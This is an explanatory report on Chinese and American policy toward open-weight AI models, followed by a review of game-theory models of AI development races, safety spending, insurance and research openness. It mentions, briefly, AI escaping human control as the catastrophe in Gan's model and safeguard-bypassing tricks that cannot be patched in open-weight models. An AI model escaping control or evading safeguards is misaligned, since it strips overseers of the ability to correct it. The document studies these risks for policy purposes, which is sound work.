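Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger for Chinese restrictions on open models. Anthropic's Mythos model found long-standing flaws in widely used software, and an open Chinese model with similar abilities could help criminals attack Chinese systems. A disaster traced to the model could also damage China's reputation. But Webster points out that China is already vulnerable to skilled foreign governments, and that an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. Officials might therefore tolerate a more capable model than outsiders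 expect.

A demonstration that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm China's leaders. Even then, they could order developers to filter training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, without restricting open release.

Webster's last consideration is that China is behind, so its officials can expect American developers to run into new dangers first. That would give Beijing time to stop a release or require safeguards. This reason for tolerating open models weakens as Chinese developers catch up.

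### Signs of closure in China

Some Chinese companies closed models for business reasons before the government intervened. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, and Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, because Alibaba is a large cloud provider with the infrastructure to serve users and other products to sell them. Moonshot's technicians said in May 2026 that their research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

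Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed too, but two days after Xi's speech it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist suspects the speech was the reason. Yicai's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* instead credits other Chinese companies' success in winning users with cheap open models. K3 had come out three days before the announcement, so the timing fits both explanations.

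China's government was already considering restrictions by 7 July, when Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the possible limits to the temporary export controls the United States placed on Anthropic's newest models in June because of their hacking abilities. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, responded within days by arguing that AI security comes from openness, as Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*.

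On 16 October the Commerce and Science ministries published draft export controls. They would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

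No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), but K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the second. The draft would also ban the export of some technologies outright, including AI highly capable of cyberattacks.

These controls may be milder than they look. They exempt technology that is already public, and the government has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says the main question is whether automatic licensing will mean extra paperwork or give Beijing real control over open models. The draft has not stopped large releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has about 2.8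 trillion parameters, on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared.

The ministry's stated aim is to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. If so, they are a direct example of state rivalry reducing openness.

### The American response

The US government has tried to encourage American open models while threatening the Chinese developers of competing ones. The 2025 AI Action Plan supported open release mainly indirectly, through measures such as better access to computing power for startups and academics. The government has little power over weights that are already public. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before it took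 effect.

American companies release some open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo, but the leading developers withhold their best ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, these developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The institute proposes protecting developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in exchange for regular releases of capable open-weight models.

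Distillation is also central to the dispute with China. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation of American models a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports, and Beijing promised to retaliate. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies have built rival models partly on American work and sold them cheaply to American customers. Several of the companies deny the accusations.

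OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI warned about distillation but said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and it wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that such rules could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and would gain from restrictions on open ones, though this doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models.

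Advocates of open models also object that action against distillation could restrict models whose developers never copied anyone. Distillation is hard to prove or disprove, because a model's weights don't reveal its training data and most developers keep that data secret. Text written by American models is all over the internet, so a developer may train on some of it by accident. It is also normal for a company to distil its own models. Moonshot says it trained nine specialised models and distilled them into K3. A government would have to distinguish these cases from copying, and if it made developers prove they hadn't copied, an honest one might have to publish its training data or leave the market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

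Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests testing every model, American or Chinese, for dangerous capabilities and making market access depend on the results. This would address the safety risk without anyone having to establish where a model's training data came from, but it would not help American companies that believe Chinese developers have stolen their work.

### Does state rivalry reduce openness or move it?

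So far, the rivalry between the United States and China seems to have shifted openness to China, the country that is behind, more than it has reduced openness overall. American chip controls gave Chinese companies a reason to let others run their models, and distrust of China gave them a reason to let customers host the models themselves. American developers had started closing their models earlier, mostly for commercial reasons.

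Some developers withhold their best weights even when they are behind. Zhipu kept its flagship closed in 2024, ByteDance still keeps its flagship closed, and Meta closed its newest model while trailing its American competitors. The companies that publish their best weights tend to be short of chips or of customers who trust them, so they give up less revenue by publishing. Alibaba, which has plenty of infrastructure and customers, has wavered most about publishing.

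State rivalry has also begun to reduce openness directly, but most of the evidence is recent and consists of proposals or threats. The clearest example is the top-ten condition in China's draft controls. Unlike a limit on hacking ability, which would apply to a dangerous model whatever its rank, this condition would apply even to a harmless model if it were among the best in the world. Chinese developers' models will meet the condition more often as they catch up.

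## Why might a race lead developers to do less safety work?

Rivalry could reduce safety work even if every developer wants its models to be safe. Safety research and testing take staff, time and computing power that could go into a stronger model or an earlier release, so a developer that does more of it may lose to one that does less. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when rivalry should lead developers to do less safety work. Their results follow from assumptions about incentives and are not evidence that any developer has cut its safety work.

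### A race in which precautions cost speed

The model that later work most often cites comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
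- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

The last quantity, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team loses when someone else succeeds instead. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

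Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. To overtake it, the follower has to set its own safety below *s* − *d*. Its chance of success, and so its payoff, would then be less than *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

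*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader picks the highest level that satisfies this, so *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and it holds for any number of teams if *d* is the gap between the first and the second.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, the risk is 60% at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.2. A smaller lead has the same effect as more enmity. At *e* = 0.5, halving the lead to 0.1 raises the risk from 60% to 80%.

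The leader takes the risk even though it is already ahead, because a follower that hates losing would gamble on a less safe AI if the leader went any slower. A follower that would be fairly content with the leader's success is less tempted to gamble, so the leader can be careful.

### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

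| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race usually becomes more dangerous when more teams join it, and when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, can see when cutting corners on safety would benefit it, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has to choose one level of safety for every situation.

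Both results have exceptions. In the last row of the table, where cutting corners matters a lot, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if μ is high. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

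The knowledge in this model is about how capable each team is. The model does not include sharing safety methods, which could let a team be safer without slowing down, so it gives no reason to keep safety information secret.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks more closely at the number of competitors. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

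If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each firm also races harder when it has more competitors.

Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Executives who warn about AI while spending billions to build it may therefore be acting consistently.

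The same cutoff determines what happens when every firm gets more resources. AGI always comes sooner. But when there are few firms, they also spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of catastrophe, whereas in a crowded industry the risk goes up. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry. (American chip controls are a different case, since they reduce one country's resources and leave its rivals' alone.)

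Two changes could reverse the shift from safety to speed. One is consolidation, which leaves each firm with fewer rivals to compete with. The other is for one firm to commit to going slower and spending more on safety. If its competitors believe the commitment, they should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some companies ask for regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut safety. Companies could also ask for it because they want to keep out new competitors.

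The model's result that more firms make the race riskier assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. This assumption fits frontier AI poorly, because spending has grown every year and new entrants bring their own money. More firms could still make the race riskier, but the model would support that conclusion less directly.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, but real developers watch each other and change their plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which here means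 advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

What they do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, because the profits they would give up by pacing are worth more than the protection.
- If it is moderate, they may end up either racing or pacing, and each outcome is stable once both firms expect it.
- If it is high, racing at all times is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

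The middle case arises because a firm's profits fall when its rival improves. If both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but faces a rival that also grows more slowly. A firm that slows down alone gives up the same growth without that benefit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that start level would each earn about 0.40 if both slowed down and 0.345 if both raced. These figures account for future profits and the chance of disaster. But a firm with a small lead would get only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so it races too.

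Some executives have described their own position similarly. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), opens with this exchange.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety knowledge advances faster, the danger is greater and firms care more about future profits. Secrecy makes it harder, because developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm could agree to pace and then quietly speed up. If safety advances at half the full speed of AI development, a firm that hides its progress for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, pacing fails if rivals take longer than a certain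 time to detect that a firm has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their internal progress.

This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The difference comes from timing. In a race where everyone chooses once, a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge whether cutting corners is worth the risk. In a race that goes on for years, a firm can also use it to check whether its rival has kept to an understanding, and a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Frontier AI seems closer to the second kind of race, since developers release new models every few months. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy could hinder the trust needed for an agreement.

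Even in a long race, more transparency isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms decide when to stop for good, and each is unsure whether its rival is one that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

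These two models are mainly about speed. They show how a developer could build AI systems faster than its researchers can make them safe, even without cutting its safety budget. They can't show whether competition reduces safety budgets, because neither lets a firm spend more to advance safety knowledge.

### When customers pay for safety

The race models discussed so far treat precautions as a cost. The opposing argument is that safety attracts customers. A bank won't let its customers use an AI model that leaks their data, and a company that has had one bad experience can switch to a competitor. Developers would then compete to offer safer models.

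Suppose we extend Armstrong's model so that customers' preference for safe products offsets half of the speed lost to precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2 without falling behind, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. If customers' preference offset all of the lost speed, the leader would have no reason to cut safety.

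In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that insurers have much less room to make companies more careful about small risks and accidents involving their products, because market forces already add to the pressure from legal liability. Market pressure is weaker when the seller knows more about a product's dangers than the buyer does, so markets reward developers most for safety that customers can see.

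Markets do much less to prevent what Trout calls catastrophic non-product accidents. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Such accidents are also too rare for customers to learn from experience which developer is more careful. A model with a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year would almost always look as safe as one with a one in a hundred chance.

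Legal liability doesn't fill the gap, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, nine-tenths of the loss would fall on other people, and the developer has little financial reason to prevent that part. Trout adds several other problems:

- Safety research has large upfront costs, and competitors can use the results without paying for them.
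- A disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did for nuclear power, so each company bears only part of the damage it causes.
- Young industries tend to attract overconfident founders.

Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and may therefore favour insurance, although the company did not fund the research. The argument that markets neglect catastrophic risks doesn't depend on this proposal.

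Commercial competition could increase one kind of safety work while reducing another. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting customers or giving them false information than to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Some work helps with both, since a model that reliably follows its developer's instructions is a better product and probably less dangerous. But a developer could still increase its total safety budget while doing less of the work that matters most for preventing catastrophes.

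### What changes when the rivals are countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If either country accelerates, *c* is subtracted from both payoffs to account for the greater risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, less than one half.

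A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The table uses invented numbers, *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which make the gain 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

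When *c* = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, though they would each get 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* = 3, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers to be cautious too, but one that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it gets 3 instead of 1. The countries then need to convince each other that they will be cautious, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that they would need ways to verify what the other is doing.

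A country that expects its rival to accelerate ignores the risk of catastrophe, since it will bear the cost *c* whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the risk does not affect the decisions of the United States or China because a catastrophe would hit both, and that making each side bear the cost of catastrophe would reverse this result.

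This depends heavily on the assumption that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If a second one added enough to the risk, the cautious country would stay cautious. In the example, an extra loss of more than 2 would be enough. Abraham and colleagues list other assumptions that could change the outcome. The country that comes second might gain by learning from the first one's mistakes, or a minor accident might turn the public against AI and slow the country that had rushed. The two governments might also disagree about the size of the risk.

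In another version of the model, the countries choose again between caution and acceleration in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when the countries gain more in each round from joint caution than from joint acceleration. If a government thinks AGI is only a round or two away, it has little future cooperation to lose by breaking the agreement.

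State rivalry affects the earlier models mainly through enmity and the size of the prize. If a disaster is worth nothing to either side, enmity in Armstrong's model is 1 − *B*/*A*, where *A* is the winner's payoff and *B* is the loser's. Suppose two American companies are racing for a payoff of 10, and the loser would still get 8 because it could go on selling products in a country that is richer and safer for having AGI. Enmity is then 0.2, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe. A government that expects to get only 2 if a hostile country wins has an enmity of 0.8, and with the same lead the risk of disaster is 75%. Military uses of AI would raise enmity, since they make winning more valuable and losing more dangerous. In the games in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the prospect of decisive new weapons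 and pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentive to compete. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win.

Enmity between states may not be higher than enmity between companies. A start-up that loses may go bankrupt, while the United States and China would probably both survive coming second. The clearer difference is that a government could stop a race between domestic companies by making them all follow the same safety rules, so that none gains an advantage over the others by cutting corners, whereas nobody has that power over two governments. A state project could also stay secret for longer than a company's next product, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model longer secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain.

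In Abraham and colleagues' model, rival governments can show restraint provided that both believe the shared risk is large compared with the prize. It is unclear whether the Chinese and American governments believe this.

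## Does sharing research make a race safer or more dangerous?

The race models discussed so far mostly take for granted what each developer knows about the others. In practice developers decide what to publish, and what they publish can change the race. They can share three kinds of information:

- Capability methods are ways of building stronger models, such as algorithms, training techniques and code.
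- Capability levels are how strong a developer's models are, including unreleased ones, and how soon it expects better ones.
- Safety methods are ways of finding and reducing the harm that models could do.

A single technical report may explain how a company trained its model, how well the model performs and how the company taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have come to different conclusions about openness partly because they study different kinds of information.

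### Bostrom's arguments about openness

Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, considered these kinds separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Most leading developers still published a great deal at the time.

He worries mainly about sharing capability methods. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them get close to the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose that an advanced AI needs six months of extra safety work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would have to let a competitor overtake it. If many competitors are close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if the safeguards make the AI slower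 or less capable.

Published research probably narrows leads. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers roughly halve the American lead by drawing on American work, but that estimate also covers distillation, smuggled chips and theft, so published papers account for only part of the effect.

Bostrom also expected openness to speed up AI research, which would leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already shared most of their work, so they had less to gain from further openness than other researchers. He thought this effect was fairly weak, because a small change in openness would not change the speed of research much.

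On the other side, openness lets outsiders check a developer's work. Outsiders who can't examine a secret system can't make it safer, but they can't make it more powerful either, so at first sight secrecy affects both kinds of work equally. Bostrom suggested that safety work gains more from outside help. A developer soon finds out if its model is weaker than it hoped, but it can go on believing that an unsafe model is safe until something goes wrong. Outsiders are also more likely to work on safety for the public's benefit, since they don't profit from the model. (An unusually careful developer might find that outsiders were less careful than its own staff.)

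Openness could also reduce enmity, because a developer that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's AI has less reason to rush. This works only if the promise to share is hard to break. Bostrom pointed out that a project could publish freely while advanced AI was far off and stop later, which would avoid most of the danger from narrow leads. But competitors who expected the change would have no reason to trust the project. OpenAI's history looks much like this, with open publication early on and less openness later.

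Some people favour openness because they don't want a small group to control advanced AI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such control less likely. He was more doubtful that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

Bostrom concluded that developers should share safety methods, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. He thought that disclosing capability levels would help society prepare and help governments see when to step in, but that it might also intensify the race. For capability methods, timing matters most. A method published long before anyone builds dangerous AI would have spread anyway, so publishing it makes little difference. He called the analysis preliminary and did not try to measure any of these effects.

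### Does a publication help attackers or defenders?

These arguments are mostly about disasters that developers cause themselves, but published research also reaches people who want to do harm. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. The chance that someone releases it rises as more groups get the technology, so publishing the method would help attackers far more than defenders.

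Publishing research on software flaws can help defenders more than attackers. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a widely used program, its maker can release a fix to everyone, and attackers can then exploit the flaw only on machines whose owners haven't installed the update. The researcher can reduce the risk further by telling the maker first and publishing later.

The way a developer releases its model also affects how quickly defenders can act. If someone discovers a trick that makes models ignore their safeguards, the developer of a closed model can block it for all users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing the trick is therefore riskier when many people use open-weight models.

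A single release can help both attackers and defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack on its platform, and attackers could have downloaded the same model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which made the model less useful to hackers but probably also to defenders.

### What if every lab published at once?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Bostrom's. In his model, labs that published all their capability methods immediately would slow down. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has four parts:

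1. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets 5%. The lab chooses how much to spend on capability research, called its research share, and keeps to that share throughout.
2. Each month carries some risk of catastrophe, called the hazard, which Gan interprets as AI escaping human control. The hazard rises with the AI's capability and with the speed at which capability is growing, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.
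3. The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything they have at stake. Finishing early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two equally fast rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.
4. Each lab picks the research share that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others do.

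A catastrophe at one lab would destroy what all three have at stake. But a lab deciding whether to speed up considers only its own expected loss from the added risk, which is a third of the total. It keeps all of the benefit of finishing sooner, some of which comes at its rivals' expense.

If one of three labs halves its research share from 50% to 25%, its takeoff is delayed by only about four months. Gan assumes that research output grows with the square root of computing power and that computing power doubles every six months, so the output from a fixed share doubles every year. A lab's total research after *T* months is then proportional to 2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1. At a 50% share the lab finishes in 18 months, so the takeoff takes 2<sup>1.5</sup> − 1 = 1.83 units of research. Halving the share divides output by √2, so the lab must continue until 2<sup>*T*/12</sup> − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2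 = 2.59, which happens after 22.1 months.

The lab has lost only about four months, but Gan's formulas imply that its expected payoff would still fall by about 1%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to 28%, but the lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 27%. If all three labs halved their research shares, none would fall behind, and each lab's expected payoff would rise by about 35%.

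The table shows how fast the labs go in three situations. Under a common rule, all the labs use the research share that gives them the highest joint payoff.

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

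The differences come from how much safety a lab must gain before it will wait. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing lab will wait only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 points.

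Now suppose that all three labs publish their capability methods immediately. They then work from the same frontier and finish at the same time, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize. Each lab still takes into account only a third of the hazard it adds. But its extra research also brings its finish forward by only a third as much as before, because it is now one of three contributors. The two effects cancel out, so the labs choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

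Bostrom and Gan both discuss capability methods, but they imagine different degrees of openness. In Bostrom's scenario, leads are small and a developer can still get ahead by skipping precautions, whereas in Gan's ideal case nobody can get ahead. Partial openness might therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

Gan acknowledges that publication is only partial in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start. In this model, a head start of six months, the length of Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers, would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by nearly 1.6. Labs also keep some findings private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The model doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. If only American labs published, they would lose their leads over one another and part of their lead over China.

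Gan also assumes that three labs sharing their findings advance no faster than one lab would alone. If sharing made research more productive, as Bostrom expected, the labs would still have a reason to slow down, but they might not take 69 months.

The numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. The 18 months is therefore an input to his model, while the 69 months is a result. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%. If that risk is below about 12%, labs don't choose the 50% share however strong the competition is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

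### Knowing how strong a rival is

Disclosing capability levels raises a different problem, because a developer can learn that a rival is close behind without learning how to build anything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. They keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' rules, so each side's performance is its capability minus its safety level, but they add luck. If the two sides' performances are *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first side wins with probability

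1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>))).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small performance lead affects the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the winner is random. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time at *m* = 2 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong's model.

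More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win them. A race is safest when neither state knows even its own capability, because a state that can't tell whether it is behind has little reason to take risks.

The more practical comparison is between states that know only their own capability and states that also know each other's. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability tend to compete less, whereas two that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In an example with enmity of 0.9, it becomes stronger at about *m* = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Public capabilities are safer than private ones below that level but more dangerous above it. The latter result agrees with what Armstrong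 and colleagues found for bitter rivals.

They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| What rivals knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were secret | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities were public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's progress, and the United States rushed to build missiles because it thought it was far behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while the United States had 40. The space race shows the danger of disclosure, since the public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

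These cases are weak evidence for the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. Khrushchev's boasts and Sputnik both date from October 1957, so it's hard to separate the American reactions to each. The missile race was also largely about building more of a weapon that both sides already had, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to invent something.

It is unclear how decisive the race in frontier AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology builds on an existing one, and most frontier models are refinements of the same basic design. But customers can switch when a better model comes out a few months later, so a small lead may not win much. A small lead could matter more if the prize is military.

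Their states also choose a safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh find more benefit in disclosure because their firms can check on each other over time, but disclosure matters only when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, firms race even if they learn of each other's progress quickly. When it is high enough, they can hold back even if progress stays hidden for a long time.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offer some experimental evidence on how people react to a rival's position. They paired volunteers, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%,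 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The players' choices did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of their two full analyses. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone. Since all the players could see how their opponents were doing, the experiment didn't test whether hiding that information would have made them more careful.

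### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader could also share capability methods if its rival gives something up in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a race in which two states build up knowledge over time. Each discovery brings some benefit, but a few turn out to harm both states. The first state to reach a major milestone, such as an AI that transforms the economy and military power, gains a large advantage. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if its rival agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

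The leader can't just pay the laggard to stay out. If it paid everything upfront, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in instalments, the leader would have no reason to continue once the laggard was too far behind to catch up. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. The agreement therefore depends partly on the narrow lead that worried Bostrom.

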